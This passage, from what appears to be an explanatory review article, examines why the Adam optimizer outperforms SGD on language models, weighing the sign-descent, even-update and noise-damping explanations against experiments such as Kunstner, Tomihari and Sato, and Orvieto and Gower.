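| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | 256 | 23,400 | 60,000 | 800 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18, a convolutional network | 64 | 78,100 | 50,000 | 800 |
| Predicting words (Penn Treebank) | Two-layer transformer | 16 | 165,900 | 26,520 | 3,200 |
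| Predicting words (WikiText-2) | Six-layer Transformer-XL | 20 | 32,600 | 16,240 | 320 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | DistilBERT, already trained on other text | 32 | 13,705 | 87,680 | 60 |

Batch sizes count images, text sequences or question–answer pairs. Kunstner and colleagues also tested three batch sizes between the smallest and the full batch, each about four times the previous one. For every optimizer and batch size, they searched a grid of constant learning rates, running each candidate with three random seeds. They chose the rate whose worst seed had the lowest final training loss. They tested each optimizer without momentum and with a momentum constant of 0.9, and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. They compared the optimizers by training loss because they wanted to know why SGD fails to make progress on the training data.

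Adam's lead over SGD was as large in full batch as in small batches, or larger, especially on the language tasks. On Penn Treebank, Adam ended with a lower loss in full batch than with batches of 16, despite taking about a fiftieth as many steps, while SGD ended with a higher loss. Adam without momentum also beat SGD with momentum on the language tasks in large batches, so averaging gradients cannot be the main source of the lead.

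A full-batch run makes many more passes over the data but updates the weights far less often, so SGD might do poorly in these comparisons only because it made too few updates. Kunstner and colleagues therefore also compared the losses after similar numbers of steps. Among the language tasks, the step counts matched most closely on Penn Treebank, at 3,200 to 3,320 for every batch size. They matched poorly on SQuAD, where they ranged from 2,741 down to 60. The gap between Adam and SGD again grew with the batch size on the language tasks.

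To compare batch sizes at the same number of steps, they had to stop the smallest-batch runs after only one or two epochs on the language tasks, before either optimizer had trained the model well. So they also compared the full loss curves. At most batch sizes, SGD's loss followed nearly the same curve step for step, so removing noise barely helped it. Adam reached a similar or lower loss in fewer steps as the batch grew. Whatever holds SGD back on these tasks is therefore present even when the gradient is exact.

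The image tasks showed no such clear pattern. On CIFAR-10, SGD improved with batch size as much as Adam did. The researchers suspected that the cause was batch normalization, which rescales signals inside ResNet18 using statistics of the current batch.

### Which simpler rule behaves like Adam?

If Adam's lead exists without noise, a simple rule that doesn't average squared gradients might reproduce it. To test this, Kunstner and colleagues repeated the experiments with normalized gradient descent, which keeps the gradient's direction, and sign descent, which changes it.

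The performance of sign descent depended heavily on batch size. At the smallest sizes it was the worst of the four methods and could do worse than plain SGD. It improved faster than the others as the batches grew. In full batch it closed most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, and on some tasks it beat Adam.

Normalized gradient descent did better than sign descent with small batches, and it also improved as batch size grew. But its improvement levelled off earlier, and it did worse than sign descent in full batch. Normalized gradient descent can already correct the overall length of a step, so sign descent's remaining advantage must come from changing the relative sizes of the steps in different coordinates.

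Momentum improved both Adam and sign descent, and the two performed similarly whether both had it or neither did, which rules out momentum alone as the cause of the resemblance. On the two word-prediction tasks, some randomness remained even in full batch because the transformers used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. When Kunstner and colleagues removed dropout, all the methods reached lower training losses, but sign descent still closed most of the gap.

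The evidence has clear limits, most of which the researchers stated. They published the losses only as curves, so "most of the gap" is a judgement from the plots. The models were small even for 2023. Full-batch training was also slow: 320 steps on WikiText-2 took eight to ten hours, whereas 32,600 steps with small batches took one or two. Kunstner and colleagues therefore warned that their results may describe only the beginning of training for large models. They also kept the learning rate constant. A warm-up or gradual decay might have reduced SGD's problems, particularly if the loss surface near the starting point differs from the rest.

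The experiments' most important limit is that, as Kunstner and colleagues wrote, the similarity to sign descent does not explain why Adam outperforms SGD, though it "might give an indication of how". On their conference poster, they said that sign descent is simpler to analyse but that they were "still missing a complete theory for why it helps". Explaining Adam in terms of signs therefore replaces a hard question about Adam with an easier but still unanswered one about why sign descent helps.

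### Lion: an optimizer that drops the damping factor

In the same year, a computer search for better optimizers found a sign method. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, represented each optimizer as a short program. The search repeatedly picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered a line in the copy. It scored each new program by training a small model for up to 20 minutes. The whole effort used about 3,000 days of computation on Google's TPU chips. The researchers then tested promising programs on larger tasks.

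Every program in the starting population was AdamW, which divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$. The winning program instead divided a running average $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2} = |m|$, which gives the sign of $m$. This change replaced the damping factor γ with 1 in every coordinate.

Chen and colleagues simplified the program and named it Lion, short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum". Apart from weight decay, its rule is

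$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t,$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ by default. Both constants here apply to averages of the gradient, since Lion keeps no average of squares. If they were equal, Lion would be Signum. With the default values, the latest gradient has a weight of 10% in the step but only 1% in the stored average, so Lion remembers about a hundred steps and still reacts quickly to new gradients.

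Lion did best on images. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of vision transformers by up to 2 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues first trained the networks on a larger image collection, Lion reached the same accuracy as its rivals with as little as a fifth of the computation. It performed similarly to Adam or better on language modelling. Google adopted it for a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

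The search started from AdamW, so we can read its result as a test of which parts of AdamW are unnecessary. The average of squared gradients was unnecessary, at least on the tasks Chen and colleagues tried. They also found that Lion's advantage grew with the batch size and shrank at batch sizes below 64, which agrees with what Kunstner and colleagues saw in sign descent. On some large language and image–text data sets, the difference between Lion and AdamW was not statistically significant.

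*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that independently arrived at sign-based updates, but the winning optimizer combined them with adaptive terms like Adam's. The search scored optimizers on runs of only 500 steps, so the combination may not be the best one for long training.

Lion has not made Adam obsolete. *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, a 2026 ICML tutorial by Mark Schmidt, who co-authored the 2023 experiments, describes most of the many attempts to improve on Adam as failures. In the self-tuning track of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, the only entry to beat the AdamW baseline was AdamW with different step sizes. But the sign-descent view doesn't need a method that beats AdamW. If a method without γ can match it, γ was not essential on those tasks.

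### A convergence proof built on signs

The view has also helped theorists. Most proofs that Adam converges treat it as SGD with a separate learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, for each coordinate. This is awkward because that learning rate can rise as well as fall, and $v$ depends on the same gradients as $m$. In *Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead wrote the update as $\eta\,\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$ and treated $\gamma$ as a single random quantity.

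Their argument follows the change in the loss over one step. If every sign were right, the loss would fall by about $\eta\,\gamma_j\,|g_j|$ for each coordinate $j$, where $g_j$ is the true gradient. They then subtract a cost for curvature and a cost for wrong signs. The chance that $m_j$ has the wrong sign is at most

$$\frac{\text{average size of } |m_j - g_j|}{|g_j|} .$$

So large gradients rarely get the wrong sign, and a wrong sign on a small gradient does little harm. The harm is proportional to $|g_j|$, so when we multiply it by the chance of a wrong sign, the size of the gradient cancels. The expected harm then depends only on how much $m$ differs from the true gradient and on the upper bound on γ from the previous section.

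A longer memory brings $m$ closer to the true gradient if the weights move slowly enough. Peng and colleagues therefore lengthen the memory and reduce the learning rate as the planned number of steps $T$ grows. Under their assumptions, the average length of the gradient then shrinks in proportion to $1/T^{1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. Earlier proofs for Adam had an extra factor of $\ln T$.

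The same calculation shows why sign methods need averaging. Without momentum, $m$ is just the latest batch gradient, so its distance from the true gradient stays as large as the noise. According to Peng and colleagues, signSGD is therefore guaranteed to converge only to a region whose size depends on the noise. Momentum does not change the best possible rate for SGD, because opposite errors already cancel across its steps.

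The proof does not explain why Adam beats SGD, because SGD also attains the rate $1/T^{1/4}$. It also requires the memory in $m$ to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, which could mean hundreds of steps in a run of 100,000. In practice, developers usually keep the memory at about ten steps.

The main result assumes that at each step the values of γ in different coordinates are drawn independently from the same distribution. No coordinate would then be consistently noisier than another in a way that Adam's damping could exploit, which is what the shuffling experiment seemed to show. To support this assumption, Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a GPT-2 language model with 350 million weights, and repeatedly drew two random groups of 10,000 coordinates from the same layer. A statistical test found no difference between the groups' values of $m/\sqrt{v}$.

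But two random groups from one layer should look alike whether or not the condition holds. If half the layer's coordinates were always noisy and half always steady, each group would contain about the same mixture, and the test would still find no difference. The condition therefore lacks real support. Peng and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem without it, but that guarantee weakens as the smallest γ across all coordinates and steps shrinks, and γ is close to zero whenever $m$ changes sign gradually.

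### Does the resemblance survive ordinary batches?

The main objection to the sign-descent view is that nobody trains large models in full batch. Adam may resemble sign descent in full-batch training and still owe its practical success to something else. Experiments by Kunstner and colleagues give this objection some support, because sign descent was the worst method at small batch sizes, where Adam still worked well.

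Srećković and colleagues also found that earlier explanations, although useful where Adam outperforms SGD, could not directly explain why SGD can beat Adam at very small batch sizes.

Kunstner and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. They took Adam's lead over sign descent in small batches as evidence that the differences between the two algorithms help there, and they allowed that unusually large gradient errors might affect training at small batch sizes. But they maintained that the main cause of Adam's lead over SGD is present even without noise, because SGD already performs poorly with exact gradients and gains little from increasing the batch size beyond a certain point. In their account, Adam's advantage comes from behaving like sign descent, and its running averages let it keep that advantage when gradients are noisy.

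The account fits the effect of batch size quite well. In a very noisy coordinate, sign descent's average movement is proportional to $\mu/\sigma$, the mean gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Making the batch four times as large halves $\sigma$ and so doubles this movement. SGD's average movement is $\mu$ times the learning rate regardless of the noise, so a larger batch makes its steps less noisy but doesn't increase their average. A method that behaves like sign descent should therefore improve relative to SGD as batches grow.

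This reply narrows the claim, however. Plain sign descent does badly at ordinary batch sizes, so resembling it cannot explain Adam's success there. The comparison has to be with a version that handles noise, and the choice of version matters. Kunstner and colleagues used the momentum of signs, which handles lopsided gradients poorly. In Orvieto and Gower's experiments at ordinary batch sizes, Signum came much closer to Adam than plain sign descent did, though they did not consider its performance satisfactory.

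Orvieto (2026), in *Training LLMs*, a talk given in Lund, reported that Signum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam but was 25% slower than Adam even at its best settings. Orvieto nevertheless concluded that the sign "is enough" and went on to ask why it works. The 96% is more informative for someone who wants to know why SGD fails on language models, but a method that is 25% slower is clearly worse for a developer with a large computing budget.

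In *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law*, another talk in Lund, Kunstner (2026) also accepted the full-batch result and looked for its cause in the very uneven frequencies of words. Rare words contribute so little to the gradient that gradient descent barely changes the weights associated with them, while sign descent moves those weights as far as any others.

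## The view that Adam works because it evens out update sizes

Gradients in a transformer can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and between weight matrices in the same layer. SGD's updates are proportional to the gradients, so they differ by just as much. If the learning rate is small enough for the weights with the largest gradients, many of the others hardly move. On this view, Adam does better because it makes all parts of the network change at a similar rate. There is good evidence that Adam evens out the updates, but much less evidence that this is why it works.

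### Two groups of weights

Suppose two groups of weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001, and every weight needs to move a distance of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD takes 100 steps to move the first group that far and 100,000 to move the second, while Adam takes 100 for both. As in the earlier toy model with two weights, an SGD learning rate that suited the second group would be far too large for the first.

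Like that model, the example assumes that both groups have equally far to go, which the gradients alone do not tell us. A weight may have a tiny gradient because the loss is nearly flat around it, or because the weight is already close to its best value. Suppose a weight $a$ starts at 1 and contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$ to the loss, so its gradient is 1. A second weight $b$ has a gradient of 0.001 in both rows of the table:

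| Contribution of $b$ to the loss | Start of $b$ | Gradient descent, learning rate 1 | Sign descent, steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0005\,b^2$ (flat) | 1 | $b$ is halfway to zero after about 690 steps | $b$ reaches zero after 100 steps |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$ (as steep as for $a$) | 0.001 | $b$ reaches zero in one step | $b$ jumps to −0.009 and then back and forth |

Equal steps help in the first case and do slight harm in the second. Even in the first case, $b$ adds only 0.0005 to the loss, compared with 0.5 from $a$, so it would take a thousand weights like $b$ to add as much as $a$ does. The view therefore holds only if transformers have many weights that have small gradients but are far from their optimal values.

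### What Liu and colleagues observed

The usual evidence comes from *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study of machine translation. Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to its input, and layer normalization rescales the signal to a standard mean and spread. The original design, Post-LN, normalizes after the addition. Pre-LN instead normalizes the input to each part, which makes training more stable.

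Liu and colleagues studied the self-attention weights in an 18-layer Pre-LN encoder, the half of a translation model that processes the source sentence. For each weight matrix, they plotted the length of its gradient and the distance the matrix moved over one epoch, dividing each value by the largest in the network. The gradients were very uneven, but the distances were similar. They found the same pattern in a 12-layer model. They concluded that SGD fails on transformers because it cannot handle unbalanced gradients.

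They traced part of the imbalance to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax weakens the gradients of the weights that produce the scores by an amount that depends on the input, so larger starting weights cannot compensate. But softmax is probably not essential to Adam's lead, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that still found a gap between Adam and SGD when attention did not use softmax.

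The plots support a narrower claim than people often cite them for. They compare whole matrices, not single coordinates. A matrix of a million weights moves a distance of 1 if every weight moves by 0.001, and also if one weight moves by 1 and the rest don't move. The plots also show net movement over an epoch, so they leave out steps that cancelled out. The optimizer was RAdam, a variant of Adam that shrinks the earliest steps.

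More importantly, the observation is only a correlation. Adam divides each coordinate's update by its recent gradient size, so its updates should be fairly even whether or not evenness is useful. Testing the explanation would require an intervention, but Liu and colleagues neither made SGD's updates as even as Adam's nor made Adam's uneven.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues found that unbalanced gradients are not the root cause of unstable training. In an 18-layer Post-LN model, the gradients shrank as they passed back through the decoder, the half that writes the translation. Switching the decoder to Pre-LN fixed this, but training still diverged. They then kept Post-LN and its shrinking gradients, but changed how much each part of the model initially relied on its own output relative to its input. This model trained well and scored 29.0 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared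 with 28.4 for Pre-LN. They concluded that relying heavily on each part's own output makes training unstable because it amplifies the effect of small changes in the weights.

This doesn't refute the view that even updates explain Adam's advantage, because all these models used an adaptive optimizer. Liu and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the optimizer had already dealt with the uneven gradients, so any remaining instability must have another cause. But the experiments cannot show that uneven gradients are why SGD fails.

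*Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (2022) reports the size of every coordinate's update throughout training, in convolutional image networks with 20 to 218 layers and no batch normalization. AdamW's updates stayed concentrated around similar sizes at every network depth. An older variant adds the weight decay term to the gradient before dividing by $\sqrt{v}$, and its updates spread out more as the networks got deeper. So Adam's updates are not always even, and details such as how weight decay is applied affect them.

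### Measuring uneven gradients

Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Understanding Transformer Optimization via Gradient Heterogeneity*, call this imbalance gradient heterogeneity and connect it to a theory of sign descent. They define it as the variation in gradient length between blocks of parameters, such as weight matrices. To compare blocks of different sizes, they divide each length by the square root of the number of weights in the block. They then summarize the variation with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if these scaled lengths are equal and approaches 1 if a few blocks account for nearly all of the total.

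| Model | Task | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a language transformer | Seven text classification tasks | 0.93–0.95 |
| ViT, an image transformer | Flowers, aircraft | 0.54, 0.60 |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network | Flowers, aircraft | 0.41, 0.43 |
| nanoGPT, a small language transformer | Predicting Shakespeare's text | 0.61 |

Tomihari and Sato measured the first three models at the start of fine-tuning, when the models had already been trained on other data and were about to be trained further on a new task. In RoBERTa, the last of the twelve layers accounted for 36% to 45% of the total, depending on the task, and the first layer for 2% to 5%.

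The training results partly match these measurements. With tuned learning rates, every optimizer trained ViT and ResNet-18 well, but SGD had trouble reducing RoBERTa's training loss on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The difficulty was mainly in fitting the training data. On unseen examples, SGD with momentum reached 75.3% accuracy, close to the 75.7% for signSGD without momentum.

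The results for nanoGPT, which Tomihari and Sato trained from scratch, fit this view less well. The model's gradients were barely more uneven than those of ViT on aircraft, with a Gini coefficient of 0.61 compared with 0.60. SGD did not fall far behind Adam on ViT, but on nanoGPT it ended with a loss of 0.96 and Adam with 0.69. Tomihari and Sato consider this result consistent with their theory, but the coefficient alone does not predict the gap. Their sign method reached 0.82, about halfway between SGD and Adam.

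### A bound that favours sign descent

Tomihari and Sato's theory explains when uneven gradients should slow down gradient descent. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of block $b$, $\lVert H_b\rVert$ the highest curvature within it, and $P_b$ its number of weights, out of $P$ in total. They define two weighted averages of curvature, each taken at the point in training where it is largest:

$$\Lambda_G = \sum_b \frac{\lVert g_b\rVert_2^2}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}\,\lVert H_b\rVert, \qquad \Lambda_P = \sum_b \frac{P_b}{P}\,\lVert H_b\rVert .$$

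If training stays in a limited region and the curvature linking different blocks is small, the number of full-batch steps needed to reduce the gradient to a target size $\delta$ is at most

$$\frac{6\,(L_0-L_*)}{P\,\delta^2}\,\Lambda ,$$

where $L_0$ is the starting loss and $L_*$ the lowest loss in the region. For gradient descent $\Lambda$ is $\Lambda_G$, and for sign descent it is $\Lambda_P$. (Both methods use the largest learning rate that the theorem allows, and the steps of sign descent shrink along with the gradient.)

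The two averages differ because gradient descent moves furthest in the blocks with large gradients, which makes the curvature of those blocks count most. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, so each block's curvature counts according to how many weights the block has.

Suppose a model has ten blocks of equal size, one with a curvature of 100 and nine with a curvature of 1. If the steep block's gradient is ten times as long as each of the others, $\Lambda_G$ is about 92 and $\Lambda_P$ is 10.9, so the bound for gradient descent is more than eight times as high. If all the gradients are equally long, both averages are 10.9. If the long gradient belongs to one of the flat blocks instead, $\Lambda_G$ falls to about 1.9, and gradient descent has the lower bound.

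The gradients therefore have to be uneven, and the large ones have to fall where the loss curves most, as they did when Tomihari and Sato measured RoBERTa. This brings their account close to the view that Adam corrects for curvature. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) attributes the same kind of failure to SGD's single learning rate when curvature differs between blocks.

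The comparison also has two weaknesses. First, the two methods have different targets. Gradient descent must bring the root-mean-square gradient down to $\delta$, while sign descent only has to bring down the average absolute gradient to $\delta$, and that average is never larger than the root mean square. If one weight in a hundred has a gradient of 1 and the rest have none, the root mean square is 0.1 but the average is 0.01. So sign descent has an easier target exactly when gradients are uneven. Second, the small-batch version of the theorem requires the noise in each coordinate to have a standard deviation of at most about a fifth of the gradient. The noisy coordinate in the earlier example doesn't meet this condition, because its noise was ten times the gradient.

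### Where layer normalization comes in

Tomihari and Sato attribute part of the unevenness to the placement of layer normalization. As the gradient travels backwards through the network, each part of a layer multiplies it by some factor. In Post-LN, the whole gradient passes through every normalization. RoBERTa has 24 of these in its layers, so if each one shrank the gradient by 10% and nothing else changed it, only about 8% would reach the first layer. In Pre-LN, part of the gradient bypasses the normalizations through the additions, so their effects do not multiply in this way.

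To test this, they trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch for 1,000 steps. On RTE, the Gini coefficient was 0.87 without layer normalization, 0.88 with Pre-LN and 0.94 with Post-LN. The order was the same on a second task. Post-LN increased the unevenness, but most of it was present without layer normalization.

Attention may also make gradients uneven. Tomihari and Sato showed mathematically that when each token attends to only one other token, the upper limit on the gradient is highest for the value weights, which determine what information passes between tokens, and lowest for the query weights, which help determine what each token attends to. RoBERTa's attention was more concentrated than ViT's, which could help explain why its gradients were more uneven.

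### The SoftSignSGD version

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *SoftSignSGD(S3)*, argue that uneven gradients harm SGD in two ways. First, SGD needs a small learning rate to avoid diverging, which slows training. Second, weights with small gradients barely change, so the network uses less of its capacity and ends up performing worse. If the second point is right, training for longer might not fully make up for SGD's slowness. They argue that Adam avoids both problems because its updates stay close to $\pm 1$ times the learning rate.

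The paper offers little direct evidence. Its plot of uneven gradients comes from an untrained image transformer, ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, this model reached 79.5% accuracy with AdamW and 61.0% with SGD with momentum, while the two optimizers were nearly equal on ResNet-50. But Peng and colleagues took both optimizers' settings from standard recipes. When Zhang and colleagues tuned both SGD and Adam on an image transformer, SGD did better, so the gap on ViT-B/16 may come mostly from the settings.

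The paper also qualifies its claim about Adam's updates, which are usually much smaller than 1 but can occasionally come close to the ceiling of about 7.3 given earlier. When Peng and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights, every sudden jump in the loss followed a sharp rise in the largest update. Adam evens out updates far more than SGD does, but a few coordinates still take unusually large steps.

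Their optimizer, S3, removes these large steps. In place of $\sqrt{v}$ it divides by

$$\big(A[\,|g|^p\,]\big)^{1/p},$$

where $A$ is a running average and $p$ is usually 3. It uses the same memory in the numerator and the denominator, so no step exceeds the learning rate, and it gives the newest gradient extra weight.

One of their comparisons comes close to the missing intervention. When they raised AdamW's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001, the GPT-2 model's perplexity worsened from 4.78 to 4.97. With equal memories and $p = 2$, which is nearly ordinary Adam with a ceiling of 1, the higher rate improved perplexity to 4.67. At the lower rate, equal memories made almost no difference. This suggests that limiting the largest updates helps by making a higher learning rate safe. But equal memories also change how quickly the denominator responds to new gradients, so the comparison doesn't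 isolate the effect of evenness.

### Even updates without signs

A full-batch gradient step and a sign step move each weight in the same direction and differ only in how far they move it. The full-batch evidence for the sign-descent view is therefore also evidence that changing the step sizes helps.

Sign descent is the extreme case of evening out update sizes. One milder way is to divide each layer's gradient by its own length. If one layer has the gradient $(3, 4)$ and another has $(0.003, 0.004)$, both get the step $(0.6, 0.8)$. This removes the thousandfold difference between the layers but keeps the proportions within each. Sign descent gives both layers $(1, 1)$, which also evens out the coordinates within each layer.

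If the only problem is that some layers have much smaller gradients than others, normalizing each layer separately should work about as well as Adam, and Adam's resemblance to sign descent would be incidental. If gradients within a layer also need evening out, normalizing each layer separately should do worse than Adam. Experiments with this method can distinguish these cases, but Liu and colleagues' plots cannot because they show only whole matrices.

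### Does evenness explain Adam's success?

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) object that uniform update sizes describe what Adam does without explaining why it helps. They cite Liu and colleagues' result as one of several measurements that correlate with Adam's success but do not identify the property of the problem that Adam exploits. The objection is fair because, as the two cases of weight $b$ showed, equal steps help or hurt depending on why a gradient is small.

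Their own toy problem supplies a reason. Suppose that the loss is a weighted average of several equally easy problems, each with its own weight parameter $w_k$:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\tfrac{1}{2}w_k^2 .$$

The shares $\pi_k$ add up to 1. The gradient for $w_k$ is $\pi_k w_k$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies $w_k$ by $1-\eta\pi_k$. A problem with a share of 0.0005 improves a thousand times more slowly than one with a share of 0.5. In sign descent, the share does not affect the step size. The low-share problem has a small gradient because of its small share of the loss, not because its parameter is near the best value, so a full-sized step is appropriate. Sign descent helps mainly in the early steps, since with a fixed step size it can later oscillate around the minimum.

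Kunstner and colleagues argue that rare words act as these small problems in language data. They do not claim that this is the only cause of Adam's advantage, and Tomihari and Sato's results suggest that there are others. SGD had difficulty fitting RTE even though its two possible answers are almost equally common. But RoBERTa's earlier training used ordinary text full of rare words, and that training may have caused the model's uneven gradients.

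## The view that Adam's damping of noisy coordinates matters too

An Adam step is a Signum step multiplied by the damping factor γ = |m|/√v, which is small where gradients vary a lot compared with their average. On the sign-descent view, this factor is a minor refinement. Other researchers agree that taking signs explains most of Adam's lead over SGD, but argue that damping adds a further benefit that no choice of learning rate can replace. In experiments on language models, a well-tuned Signum still does worse than a well-tuned Adam, which supports their argument. It is less certain that damping helps by protecting against noise.

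### The best factor for a noisy sign

Balles and Hennig worked out how far a weight should move when the sign of its gradient is unreliable. Let $s$ be the sign of the true gradient and ρ the chance that a batch gradient has the same sign. Suppose we multiply the batch sign by a factor γ and want the result to be as close as possible to $s$. The squared error is $(1-\gamma)^2$ when the sign is right and $(1+\gamma)^2$ when it is wrong, so its average is

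$$\rho(1-\gamma)^2+(1-\rho)(1+\gamma)^2 = 1-2(2\rho-1)\gamma+\gamma^2 .$$

This is lowest at $\gamma = 2\rho-1$, which gives a full step when the sign is always right and no step when it is right half the time.

If the noise follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then ρ depends only on the relative noise $r = \sigma/|\mu|$. The best factor and Adam's factor are

$$2\rho-1 = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,r}\right), \qquad \gamma_{\text{Adam}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

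where erf is the error function, which gives probabilities for the bell curve. Adam's formula assumes that $m$ and $v$ equal the true averages.

| Relative noise $r$ | Chance that the sign is right | Best factor | Adam's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Adam's factor is about 25% too large in very noisy coordinates. The excess is nearly the same in all of them, so a slightly lower learning rate would correct it.

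The calculation's target is the sign of the true gradient, so it shows how to imitate noise-free sign descent, not how to reduce the loss fastest. It also applies to the sign of a single batch gradient, whereas Adam multiplies the sign of $m$, as Balles and Hennig pointed out. In the earlier example of a noisy coordinate with $r = 10$, the sign of $m$ is right about two thirds of the time. The best factor is then 0.34, more than three times Adam's 0.10, so by this standard Adam with momentum damps noisy coordinates too strongly.

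*Clarifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) raises two more objections. First, the best factor depends on the true gradient, which is not available to the optimizer. The optimizer could use $m$ instead, but if $m$ is accurate enough for that, it is unclear why the optimizer should not use its sign and take the full step. Second, the best factor depends on which quantity is scaled. If we scale the gradient instead of its sign, and still want to approximate the true sign, the resulting step is $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$, so Adam damps too little. Adam's factor is therefore close to optimal under one reasonable criterion but not under others, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

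### Signs and damping tested separately

Balles and Hennig separated the two ingredients by comparing four methods:

| | No damping | Damping |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | SGD with momentum | M-SVAG |
| Sign of the averaged gradient | Signum | Adam |

M-SVAG was their own invention. It multiplies $m$ by an estimate of the factor that brings it closest, on average, to the true gradient.

They trained convolutional networks on three image datasets (Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a small recurrent network on *War and Peace*, one character at a time. They tuned each method's learning rate and repeated the best run ten times. Damping never hurt performance, and M-SVAG clearly beat SGD with momentum on CIFAR-100 and *War and Peace*. But Adam and Signum performed identically on CIFAR-100, and on all three image tasks, whether a method took signs mattered more than whether it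 damped. The two methods without signs did best on *War and Peace*.

In these experiments, damping helped SGD more clearly than it helped the sign methods. The text model was tiny by later standards and was not a transformer, so the result is weak evidence about the models on which Adam has its largest lead.

### What damping is worth in a language model

Orvieto and Gower investigated the question in transformers by training more than 1,300 language models. They tuned the learning rate, momentum and clipping of the simpler methods, because settings that suit Adam may not suit them. The table shows the perplexities for models with 160 million weights and three quantities calculated from them. The extra loss is a method's average loss per token minus Adam's.

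| Optimizer | Perplexity | Extra loss | Share of SGD's gap closed | Share of clipped SGD's gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Signum | 23.23 | 0.06 | 96% | 91% |
| RMSprop | 27.04 | 0.21 | 84% | 67% |
| signSGD | 36.78 | 0.52 | 53% | 6% |
| SGD with clipping | 37.76 | 0.55 | 50% | 0% |
| SGD | 53.62 | 0.90 | 0% | – |

The widely quoted figure that Signum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam is based on unclipped SGD, which performs so poorly that every other method looks good in comparison. Clipped SGD is a fairer baseline because clipping is routine, and Signum closes 91% of the gap from there. The choice of baseline matters far more for signSGD, which closes about half of the gap from unclipped SGD but hardly any of the gap from clipped SGD.

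The other well-known figure, that Signum is 25% slower, compares how much training the two methods need to reach the same perplexity. It is compatible with the 96% because the loss falls slowly late in training, so closing even a small gap can take many more steps. If doubling the length of a run lowered the loss by 0.2, for example, Signum would need about 23% more steps to close its gap of 0.06.

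RMSprop differs from signSGD only in averaging the squared gradients in its denominator over past steps, and this lowers perplexity by 9.74. Signum and Adam both have $m$ in the numerator, and changing the denominator from |m| to √v lowers perplexity by only 1.37. So the averaged denominator helps most when nothing else smooths the gradient, though its damping still has a small benefit when momentum is also used.

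Adam still outperformed Signum when Orvieto and Gower changed the sequence length and the training text. The constant ε does not explain Adam's lead, because at ordinary values it hardly affects Adam's perplexity. They also tried adding a fixed constant to Signum's denominator, so that weights with a very small $m$ would take shorter steps, but this did not improve Signum.

Eschenhagen and colleagues found the same ranking in larger models trained on another text collection, with ten random seeds for each result. At 1.5 billion weights, AdamW reached a perplexity of 15.96 and Signum 16.96, a difference of about 6%, the same as in the smaller model. When a model with 320 million weights was trained on eight times the usual amount of text for its size, the difference was only about 3%. Dropping the damping factor may therefore matter less in long runs.

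Lion also has no damping factor, yet it matched AdamW in its inventors' language experiments. Unlike Signum, it gives the latest gradient extra weight. Perhaps such changes to a sign method can make up for the missing damping, at least on some tasks.

### A running mean and variance

Adam is easier to interpret when its two averages have the same memory. Orvieto and Gower found that this restriction costs little, as described earlier, and used it to say exactly what the denominator measures. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, substituting the update rules into $v_t - m_t^2$ gives

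$$v_t - m_t^2 = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t^2 - \big(\beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t\big)^2 .$$

Write $\hat\sigma_t^2$ for $v_t - m_t^2$. Expanding the square and collecting terms then shows that Adam keeps track of a mean and a variance for each coordinate:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad \hat\sigma_t^2 = \beta\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \beta(1-\beta)(g_t - m_{t-1})^2,$$

and its step is $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t)/\sqrt{1+\hat\sigma_t^2/m_t^2}$.

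Suppose β is 0.9, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, so Adam's step is 0.71η. The next gradient is 0.5, five times the mean. The mean rises to 0.14, but the variance more than doubles, to 0.023, and the step shrinks slightly, to 0.68η. SGD with momentum would lengthen its step by 40%, and Signum would leave its step unchanged.

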